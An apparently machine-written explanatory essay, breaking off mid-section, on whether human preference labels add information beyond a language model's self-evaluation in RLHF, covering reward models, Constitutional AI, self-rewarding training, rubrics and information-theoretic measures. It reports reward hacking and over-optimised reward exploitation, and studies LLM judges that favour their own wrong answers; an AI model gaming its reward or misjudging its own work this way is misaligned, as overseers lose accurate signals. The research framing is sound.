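# Whether human feedback adds information beyond AI self-evaluation in preference data

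## How human and model judgements become preference data

Preference data record comparisons between answers written by language models. Each record, usually called a preference pair, holds a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers collect thousands, sometimes millions, of these pairs and use them to train models in qualities such as helpfulness, tone or caution, for which nobody can write out a single right answer. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because people supplied the labels when it began.

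Since 2022, language models have supplied a growing share of preference labels, and the judge is often the model being trained. Self-evaluation is a model's judgement of answers that it, or a copy of it, produced. These labels cost so little that developers need a reason to keep paying people, and the obvious reason would be that human labels contain information the model's own labels lack. Whether they do depends partly on what happens to a label after it is collected.

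### From one label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the choice looks easy, but the preference label does not record the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the full sentence or the polite caution at the end.

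*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes the simple screen companies use to collect such labels. A paid worker or an ordinary user sees two answers side by side and picks a point on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no tie. Developers then commonly keep only which answer won, so strong and weak preferences are recorded identically. The winner may still be incorrect, because when both answers are wrong the worker marks one as less wrong. Some pairs don't need a judge. If a developer asks a model for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", and then asks again without that condition, the first poem should win by construction.

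The pairs go into a reward model, a model whose job is to score answers. Developers usually make one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its last layer and fitting a new one that puts out a single number. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. To connect scores with labels, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

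P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that a person will choose the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. A single score therefore can't show that an answer is good.

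Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, usually by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each label. With the scores above, the loss for the person's actual choice is −ln(0.82), about 0.20. Had the person chosen Zuma, it would have been −ln(0.18), about 1.70. Each label shifts the score difference in proportion to one minus the label's predicted probability, which is 0.18 for the expected label and 0.82 for the unexpected one. A label that the reward model could already predict therefore changes it very little, whether a person or a model gave the label. The unexpected label changes it four or five times as much as the expected one, whether it reflects an insight or a misclick.

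In the last step, the developer has the language model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training maximises the expected score minus a penalty, τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

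Even in the most traditional RLHF, the person makes one choice early in the process, and from then on models score other models' outputs. To replace the person, a developer has to change only the source of the label.

### The first replacements

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) made that change at scale. They set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harm. Instead, they wrote sixteen principles in the form of short instructions and called the set a constitution. They acknowledged that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way.

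The work starts from a model that Anthropic had already trained on human feedback solely to be helpful. The researchers gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complied and named a fictitious app. The researchers then asked it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When asked to rewrite the answer, the model advised against the hacking. This is self-critique, a form of self-evaluation in which the model writes out the faults in its answer, followed here by a revision. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round.

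Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate revised answers. They did not pair the revisions with the original answers as preference data, though people sometimes describe the method that way. Automatically labelling each revision as the better answer would have been risky, because reward models trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. Which answer wins therefore depends on the standard. In samples from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the researchers often found that the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. A written self-critique is therefore weak evidence of why the revised answer was better, or of whether the model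 had found the real fault.

The preference pairs come from a later stage, when the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A feedback model receives both as a multiple-choice question, along with one of the principles, such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers then read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text. If those are 0.30 and 0.10, with the rest spread over other continuations, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the label is "A, with weight 0.75".

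Such graded labels trained a much better assistant than labels rounded to 0 or 1. They record how close the call was, which a single human click does not. But this advantage is easily lost. When the researchers let the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, the reasoning usually favoured one option so strongly that the probabilities moved to nearly 0 or 1. As a crude fix, they forced every such label into the range from 40 to 60 per cent, because otherwise the trained assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

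*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, the paper that made AI feedback famous, trained one reward model on 182,831 model-labelled comparisons on harm and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. People therefore supplied about 43 per cent of the preference pairs. Like other reward models, this one was vulnerable to over-optimisation. An assistant trained against it for too long began telling users that they were valued and cared for in most of its replies to hostile prompts.

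In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University dropped the fixed reward model and let the model in training judge its own answers (*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2024). They used Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each from 0 to 5 under a written scheme that adds a point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to expert quality. Because the scores varied, the researchers drew three for each answer and averaged them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, and the researchers dropped the prompt if the scores tied. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs. The researchers used DPO on those pairs to train a new model, which wrote and judged its own answers to produce 6,942 pairs for the next round.

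After each round, the researchers checked the judge against human rankings they had held back. The figures separate people's contribution from the loop's.

| Stage of training | Agreement with human rankings, per pair |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human-written answers only | 65.1% |
| Plus 1,630 judging examples filtered by human rankings | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% |

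The 1,630 judging examples were the model's own written evaluations, but Yuan and colleagues kept an evaluation only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. Training on these filtered examples raised the judge's agreement with people by 13.6 percentage points. Two rounds of self-training, with almost 11,000 pairs, added another 3.0 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the human data, since the filter and the test came from the same dataset, Open Assistant, and the judge may partly have learned the habits of its raters. Still, the judge kept improving without new human labels, which a fixed reward model cannot do. The wording of the scoring instruction mattered more than either the human filter or self-training. With a different five-point scheme, the model in the table's first row agreed with people on only 26.6 per cent of pairs.

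*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a later theoretical paper, analyses a simpler version with no judging prompt. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. An answer with a log-probability of −40 therefore gets a reward 6 higher than one with −46. The only outside inputs to this loop are the choice of starting model and prompts. The loop can make a model more consistent by concentrating it on answers to which it already gives high probability, and the paper cites experiments in which this reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But the loop cannot add a fact or preference that was not in the model in some form at the start.

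### What laboratories do now

Developers have largely stopped reading a label off two probabilities. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, they more commonly let the judge write out its reasoning and then choose. They also tell the judge more specifically what to look for, commonly with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt or one type of task. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles (engaging language, no needless detail).

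*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of a rubric reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where c_k is a criterion, w_k its weight and s the score of answer y on that criterion. Suppose the curator's rubric gives weight 5 to the number of artefacts, 3 to the spread of cultures and 2 to engaging language. An answer with five artefacts, all Egyptian, in lively prose earns 7, and a dull answer with five artefacts from five cultures wins with 8. If the weights for culture and prose were swapped, the lively answer would win, even though the judge's score on each criterion would be the same, so whoever sets the weights decides which answer is preferred.

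Moonshot AI, a large Chinese laboratory, combines rubrics with self-evaluation to train its open model Kimi K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them. The critic uses core rubrics that express the company's idea of a good assistant, prescriptive rubrics against reward hacking (producing answers that score high without being better), and rubrics that the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its "internal priors".

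Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of open and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the company keeps updating it with results from tasks that have checkable answers, on the theory that a critic corrected on mathematics and code will also judge essays better. That may well be true for factual errors and broken reasoning. It is harder to see how unit test results would help the critic judge whether a letter of condolence is kind. For judgements of that sort, it has to rely on its earlier training and the rubrics.

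Research from the autumn of 2026 follows the same pattern with tighter controls. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model grades its own answers against rubrics and against a Model Spec, a document that sets out intended behaviour. The model judges each criterion in a separate call, with instructions to ignore the answer's other qualities, and the rubric reward is the average of the yes-or-no verdicts. These calls include the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it, so that reasoning cannot influence the verdict.

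*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses self-evaluation to compare attempts that an automatic check can't tell apart. A software agent solves the same programming task twice, both patches pass all the tests, and the model being trained judges which attempt showed better debugging and editing. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of these verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5 (Kimi Team, 2026). Agreement, measured as macro F1, stayed mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat later in training, while coin flips would score about 0.5. The agents kept improving even though the two models disagreed on many pairs. No person reviewed those pairs, so it is unknown which model was right.

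Anthropic has moved from sixteen principles to a long constitution that gives reasons, because it no longer expects a list of standalone principles to be enough. It wants the model to understand why it should behave in a certain way, so that it can judge cases the constitution did not foresee. *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 announcement, explains that Claude models use the document to construct training data, including responses in line with its values and "rankings of possible responses", which can then train later Claude models. This is a more ambitious form of the 2022 preference labelling. The announcement gives no figures for how many rankings Claude makes or how many human labels are used alongside them.

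Other companies disclose no more. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Their spending suggests that they find human labels useful, but does not show which ones.

### Which model does the judging

People use "AI feedback" for several arrangements that differ in how much the judge has in common with the model being judged. The differences matter because a judge that shares the other model's training may well miss the same errors.

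In the closest arrangement, a model judges itself, as in *SIGMA* and in each round of self-rewarding training. Using a copy of the model as the judge is nearly the same. *AudioRSI* (2026), which covers models that reason about sound recordings, has a critic with the same weights as the answering model compare reasoning paths in pairs. A path's self-critique reward is its average result against the other paths from the same group. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, a path that beats three of its four rivals earns 0.75. *AudioRSI* adds this, with an adjustable weight, to a reward for the correct final answer, so the total reward never depends on the copy's judgement alone. When a model judges itself during training, its judgement changes with every training step, for better or worse, while a copy that the developer freezes keeps judging as it did when it was made.

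A relative is a different model from the same family. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B to grade the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to science questions. Strictly speaking, Constitutional AI also belongs here. The model critiqued its own answers, but a pretrained model without the answerer's fine-tuning labelled the preference pairs. In the variant with written reasoning, the helpful model labelled them.

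Using a stronger model from another company as the judge is further removed from self-evaluation. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a small Qwen model against about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt, and judging cost roughly $12 for fifty training steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several frontier models to grade each answer, takes the median grade on each criterion, and trains a smaller judge to reproduce it. Taking the median removes a single grader's lapses but not mistakes that most of the graders make.

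Another model can add information that a model's self-evaluation lacks. If a human label improves on a model's judgement of its own answers, a label from a stronger model might have done the same for less than a cent. A fair test of human labels therefore has to specify which judge they are compared with, and a developer with access to a stronger model should want a comparison with that model too.

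### The human input that is already there

Every arrangement described so far includes some human judgement, even those in which a model produces all the preference labels. The largest share enters before any preference data is collected, when a language model learns from an enormous body of human writing that includes reviews, arguments, corrections and advice. This is how the model can have any notion of what makes an answer rude or careful. When Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write about virtue and wisdom in *Claude's Constitution*, they expect Claude to reason with human concepts because it was trained on human text.

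Earlier human labels can influence a new preference label even when no person judges the new pair. This influence is easy to overlook because it comes through a model that someone else trained. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant shaped by human feedback, and Moonshot first trained its critic on existing preference datasets. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples and used human rankings to filter their judging data. They took their new prompts from Llama 2-Chat, whose developers had gathered over a million annotations.

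People also write the standards for judging responses. In Constitutional AI, just sixteen principles guided all 182,831 comparisons. Rubrics set more specific standards, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing them on guidance from human experts "or their high-quality proxies". In practice, a proxy is often a language model that writes the rubric from a reference answer, which makes the expert's input less direct. Models now contribute to broader principles too. The title page of Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among the contributors. Choosing the prompts is another form of human input because it determines what the comparisons are about. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts in Constitutional AI, and a model generated the other 140,335 from examples.

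A capable model already reflects a great deal of human judgement, so a developer choosing between human and AI labels is deciding whether to buy more of that judgement for each pair. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a label from a strong model. As a rule of thumb, he says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased. If he is right, adding more labels from the same model will not remove the bias, because it will recur on every new pair. At his prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels or more than a million model labels. To justify their higher price, the human labels have to catch errors that a hundred times as many model labels would leave uncorrected.

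## What it means for a human label to add information

Suppose a developer already has the model's judgement of a preference pair and is deciding whether to pay a person to label the same pair. The human label is worth something only if it leaves the developer less uncertain about which answer is better than the model's judgement alone would. Information theory has a quantity for this, the conditional mutual information:

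I(Y; H | M) = uncertainty(Y | M) − uncertainty(Y | M, H)

Y is the outside standard against which the developer checks both judges, such as a test result, an expert panel's verdict, or a later outcome. For a single pair, Y is either "A is better" or "B is better". H is the human label, M is the model's judgement, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the developer knows M, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the developer also knows H. The difference is the information the human label adds.

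Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. If answer A is better with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely to be better, 0.72 bits when one has an 80 per cent chance of being better, and 0 when there is no doubt. Averaged over many pairs, added information can't be negative, because a developer can always ignore a useless label.

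M has to be the model's full judgement, including its confidence. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, the model is right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones, and its stated confidence matches these rates. A person repeats the model's choice on the easy pairs and flips a coin on the hard ones. If the developer has kept only the model's choices, the person's labels seem to add 0.03 bits, because a disagreement shows that the pair was hard. They add nothing once the model's confidence is included, because it already shows which pairs are hard.

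Human feedback needs an equally full record, at least when people choose what to correct. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of how models learn from people's corrections to images, gives a small example. A learner must decide between two equally likely targets. The teacher corrects one spot on the image if the first target is right and a different spot if the second is. The corrected value is 0 in both cases and is consistent with both targets, so the learner gets one bit of information, all of it from the correction's location. If users choose which answers to complain about, a developer who stores the complaints but not the answers users saw and didn't complain about may lose much of the information.

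### One label, then two

Suppose that in a large set of pairs, A and B are each better half the time. The model is right on 80 per cent of the pairs and equally confident on all of them. A person is right on 70 per cent, and their errors are independent of the model's, so the person is also right on 70 per cent of the pairs the model gets wrong.

The human and the model agree on 62 per cent of the pairs. Both are right on 56 per cent and both are wrong on 6 per cent, so when they agree, their label is right about 90 per cent of the time. They disagree on the other 38 per cent. The model is right on 24 per cent and the person on 14 per cent, so when they disagree, the model is right about 63 per cent of the time. Before seeing the human label, the developer had 0.722 bits of uncertainty per pair. Afterwards, 0.459 bits remain on the agreed pairs and 0.949 on the disputed ones, an average of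 0.645. The human label therefore adds about 0.077 bits per pair.

A developer who wants the most probable label for each pair should still use the model's label whenever this person disagrees with it, because the model is more likely to be right even on those pairs. Letting the person overrule the model would lower the dataset's accuracy from 80 per cent to 70.

A second person, as accurate as the first and just as independent, can change the decision. If the two people disagree with each other, their labels cancel out and the model's answer is still 80 per cent likely to be right. Both people disagree with the model on 17 per cent of pairs, made up of 9.8 per cent where they are right and 7.2 per cent where the model is right. The developer should therefore overturn the model when both disagree with it, which raises accuracy from 80 to 82.6 per cent, although neither label alone would have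 raised it.

A human label can add information without improving decisions, because its value depends on how errors are scored. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss, and its marginal value as the reduction beyond what an existing signal already allows. The paper studies AI advice given to people, but the definition applies equally to human labels given to an AI. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the value of a signal equals its mutual information with the truth, and the first human label is worth 0.077 bits. If the loss counts wrong labels, the same human label is worth zero. Amin and colleagues also prove that a signal's marginal value can be any non-negative multiple of its value alone. One of their examples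 is a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough to justify treatment, although the two together can be.

So the 0.077 bits are useful to a developer who can make use of how certain each label is. One option is to keep the probabilities as graded labels, with 90 per cent on agreed pairs and 63 per cent on disputed ones, instead of 80 per cent on every pair. Bai and colleagues got a much better assistant from graded labels than from rounded ones. Another option is to discard the disputed pairs, which leaves 62 per cent of the data, with labels that are right 90 per cent of the time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model would have learned from the discarded pairs.

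### Why accuracy and agreement are the wrong measures

A person who copies the model's label on a random 90 per cent of pairs and reverses it on the rest is right on 74 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 80 plus 0.1 × 20), more than the independent person's 70 per cent. But these labels add no information to the model's, because the reversals don't depend on whether the model is right. The model is right on 80 per cent of the pairs where the two disagree, the same as where they agree.

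The table sets these two beside two other possible people. The model is right 80 per cent of the time in every row.

| The person | Right | Agrees with the model | Model right on disputed pairs | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 70% | 62% | 63% | 0.077 bits |
| Copies nine times in ten, otherwise reverses at random | 74% | 90% | 80% | 0 |
| Copies five times in six, otherwise reverses at random | 70% | 83% | 80% | 0 |
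| Never errs on the same pair as the model | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.236 bits |

Three of these people are equally accurate, but their labels add anything from nothing to almost a quarter of a bit. Agreement with the model is no better a guide than accuracy. Someone who copied the model on a random 62 per cent of pairs and reversed it on the rest would agree with it as often as the independent judge does, but would add nothing. A person's labels add information when the model is wrong more often where the person disagrees with it than where they agree. Showing this requires the model's judgement, the person's judgement and the outside criterion on the same pairs, so neither a labeller's test-set score nor their rate of agreement with the model is enough.

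Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, point out that a signal can have little complementary value either because it is unrelated to the truth or because the other party has already used it. A developer would want to know which reason applies, because careless labellers can be replaced or trained, but careful labellers who know only what the model knows will add little.

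Treating a copied label as independent also makes developers overconfident. A developer who sees the 74-per-cent copier agree with the model, and combines the two as if they had judged separately, will conclude that the shared label is right with 92 per cent probability, when the correct figure is 80 per cent. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and in their model it can be serious enough that people decide worse with an informative AI signal than without it.

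### Which standard counts as the truth

These numbers are undefined until someone chooses Y. With the same model, the same labels from the same person can add information under one choice of Y and none under another.

The easiest standard is a verifiable fact, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A developer who can run the check needs neither a human nor an AI judge. Human labels can be worth paying for only where the check is missing, slow or incomplete. Checks are often incomplete because, as Liu and colleagues note, verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out tone, safety and style.

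When the standard is expert judgement, Y is what a panel of experts, such as experienced doctors, would decide. An ordinary labeller's judgement is evidence of the panel's verdict, but it may well be worse evidence than the model's. Another expert is a better source, but the developer has to keep the expert whose label is being tested off the panel. If H is one of the votes that make up Y, it will appear to add information even if the expert voted at random.

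Majority taste is harder to think about, because an honest person can be "wrong". If 70 per cent of users prefer answer A, a user drawn at random will match the majority only 70 per cent of the time, without making any mistake. A model that has read a great deal of human opinion may predict the majority better than any one member of it can. Researchers often use this kind of standard. For instance, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote of four human labels to decide which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, and treated the result as the correct answer.

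If Y is instead what one particular user wants, that user determines the right answer, and a label that states the wish correctly removes all the uncertainty the model left. If the model guesses this user's choices correctly 80 per cent of the time, such a label adds the whole 0.722 bits, more than nine times what the independent judge added in the first case. People misclick and change their minds, so a hurried choice can differ from a considered wish, but only the same user can confirm whether it does. Another person's label is again only evidence of what this user wants. Liu and colleagues recommend the PRISM dataset for studying how preferences vary between people. It records who gave each judgement (1,500 people in 75 countries), so researchers can try to explain differences that are treated as noise in many other datasets.

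*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can play. In the first, they extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Y is then whatever the designers would say, and the designers may overrule a labeller whenever they like. In the second, labellers give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. In the third, labellers have authority because they are a representative group that decides how the system should behave, and their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if they disagree.

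Coyne applies this to how many teams validate their labels, which is by measuring how much labellers agree. This method makes sense if there is one right answer, whether it comes from the designers or from the facts, but not if the labels are meant to represent a divided population. In that case, disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure, and pushing labellers to agree would destroy that information.

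The authority model also limits where this calculation applies. If an AI model could predict every vote of a citizens' panel, the panel's labels would add zero bits, but that alone would not entitle the developer to dismiss the panel, just as a perfect opinion poll would not make an election unnecessary. Added information is the right measure when people are consulted because they may know something, but not when they are there to decide.

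### Whether a model's labels can contain what the model lacks

One seemingly decisive argument for human labels is that a model's own labels come from the model, so they can't contain anything it lacks, and new information has to come from outside.

Its first half is a theorem. The data processing inequality holds that no computation on a set of data can increase what the data contain about their source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to a model that trains on its own output round after round. Let X be the truth about the task and Z_t the model after round t. If nothing else enters the loop, then

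I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Random sampling doesn't help, because dice know nothing about the task. If an outside signal S enters, such as a program's test results or a human label, the limit rises:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The last term is added information, with X written for Y, S for H, and the whole model Z_t in place of its judgement M. It is an upper limit, so training won't necessarily use the signal.

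Li and colleagues also trained a judge to infer for itself what a user would want from an answer and to check the answer against that. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts, in a closed loop. The answers stayed the same and the judge's individual critiques seemed plausible throughout, but it accepted fewer answers each round and ended up rejecting almost all of them.

The second half of the argument does not follow, because a ceiling on the model's labels doesn't put any particular person above it. The people in the middle rows of the table are outside the model, yet their labels add no information. Self-training also often improves models, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' judge, so a theorem that seems to forbid this must be about a quantity other than the one developers care about.

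Shannon's measure of information does not account for the work of computing. Suppose one answer states that 2^67 − 1 is prime, and another states that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The question and the two answers already determine which is right, so in Shannon's terms even a mathematician's label would add zero bits to the text. But a judge who has to answer at a glance can only guess, with even odds of being right. For that judge, a label from someone who has done the multiplication adds a full bit.

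*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines this idea formally. Let V be the set of predictors an observer can run, and let a predictor's loss be its average −log(probability given to the true Y). The usable information, I_V(X → Y), is the lowest loss any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, minus the lowest loss any can reach after seeing X. This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V is limited, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the encrypted text and the plain text are equally informative about anything one might want to predict. For a reader with ordinary abilities, the encrypted text provides almost no usable information, so decrypting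 it creates usable information even though it adds no new facts.

Self-improvement can work in the same way. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that models often check answers better than they produce them. Finding the answer a model rates most probable can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues had models write fifty answers to a question and keep the one they rated most probable, which was often more accurate than the usual method of picking the most likely next word at each step. Training on answers chosen this way builds the result of the search into the model, so it can use knowledge it already had without writing fifty answers each time.

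*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned to play better than any person from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, so by Shannon's measure the program learned next to nothing. It is a mistake, as Finzi and colleagues say, to call that "no information".

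Extraction does run out, however. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran fifteen rounds of a method in which a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, sets itself mathematics questions and takes its own most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy peaked at round four and later declined. After each round, they also fitted a second small model to the previous round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the new text. By round three the difference had dropped to zero, so the loop was producing nothing new. This difference measures novelty rather than truth, so gibberish would score well, but it did give warning one round before accuracy peaked.

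A developer should therefore compare a human label with the label a model gives after extended reasoning, rather than with its snap judgement. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which is how much one variable helps a limited observer predict Y beyond what another variable already offers. By that measure, a human label may add a good deal to a model's snap judgement, but so may a label from the same model after ten minutes of written reasoning, which costs much less. If the human label's advantage disappears once the model has had time to reason, the developer lacked computation, and has reason to pay people only for whatever advantage remains.

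### The poems about the sun

A human label Y will add some information whenever it isn't determined by anything the model has seen. Wen and colleagues built a test that guarantees this. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They marked that poem as better. They then asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to judge which poem in each pair was better, without giving it any labels or hint of the preference.

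Wen and colleagues had designed the labelling method to draw out knowledge already present in a model. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it rules out contradictions such as A beating B while B beats A. The method had done well on standard tasks like judging mathematical solutions, but it did no better than random guessing on the poems.

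A one-line program can find the word "sun", and the model could certainly read the feature that decided every pair. But it had no information that this feature, out of the thousands on which two poems may differ, was the one that mattered to this person. No amount of analyzing the poems would supply that. The experiment was rigged to fail, as its designers say openly, so it can't show how often real preferences are like this. It does separate this kind of ignorance from the kind that more computation would fix, as with the question about 2^67 − 1.

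Labels can thus be coherent with one another and still measure the wrong thing. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, methods of this type succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. The model is not a good approximation to a person's private preference for poems about the sun. Labels that match the model's existing standard for good poems will be far more coherent than labels that match that preference.

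Telling the model what to look for may not be enough, either. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods on public statements whose truth was uncorrelated with whether they leaned left or right. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, nearly all the methods still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to such failures. On a mixture of mathematical solutions and political value judgements, the methods were about as confident about the value judgements, which have no correct label, as about the mathematics. The experiments used fairly small Llama models with no further training or written reasoning, and a current assistant would probably follow the prompt better, but it still could not know a preference that was never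 stated.

At first, a label from the sun-lover on a new pair adds one bit, the most that a label on a two-way choice can add. If M considers about a thousand simple rules equally plausible, and each labelled pair eliminates half of those that remain, then after ten or twelve labels the sun rule will be almost the only one left. M then predicts every choice, and another label from the same person with the same taste adds nothing. A user who can describe the preference could have replaced those labels with one sentence, "I like poems that mention the sun."

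## Checking a model's self-evaluation for systematic errors

Before paying people to improve on a model's judgement, a developer should get the best judgement the model can give. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first whenever it is unsure, human labels will seem to add a great deal, but a second call to the same judge with the answers swapped would too, for less than a cent. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a reward model trained on the judge's labels learns the systematic ones.

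### Earned and harmful self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good one from another model. Concern about it dates mainly from 2024, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings from that year. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as the cause. Judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, and a model can easily predict its own writing.

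Neither finding proves an error. If a strong model answers better than a weak one, a fair judge should usually choose the strong model's answer, even when the judge is that same model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, got round this by using tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and computed two rates:

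earned share = (right votes for own answer) / (all votes for own answer)

harmful rate = (votes for own wrong answer) / (all pairs where own answer was wrong)

Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 such pairs. It prefers its own answer in all 90, and in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is wrong. Its earned share is high, at 90/98 or about 92 per cent, but so is its harmful rate, at 80 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Alibaba model in the experiment, had similar results in mathematics, with an earned share of 97 per cent and a harmful rate of 86 per cent.

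Models that did better at a task also judged it more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, but the harmful rate tended to rise with ability too. Strong models are seldom wrong, but their self-evaluations usually miss the mistakes they do make.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, since it found less self-preference in larger models. It measured how much more often a judge picked its own answer than a reference panel of three strong models picked that same answer. The excess was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Much of the disagreement probably arises because this measure averages over all pairs, and few of a large model's answers are bad, whereas the harmful rate covers only the bad answers.

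### Swapping in someone else's mistake

Even a harmful rate of 86 per cent doesn't establish that a model favours its own answers. A question the model gets wrong is probably hard for it, so it may well misjudge answers to that question whoever wrote them.

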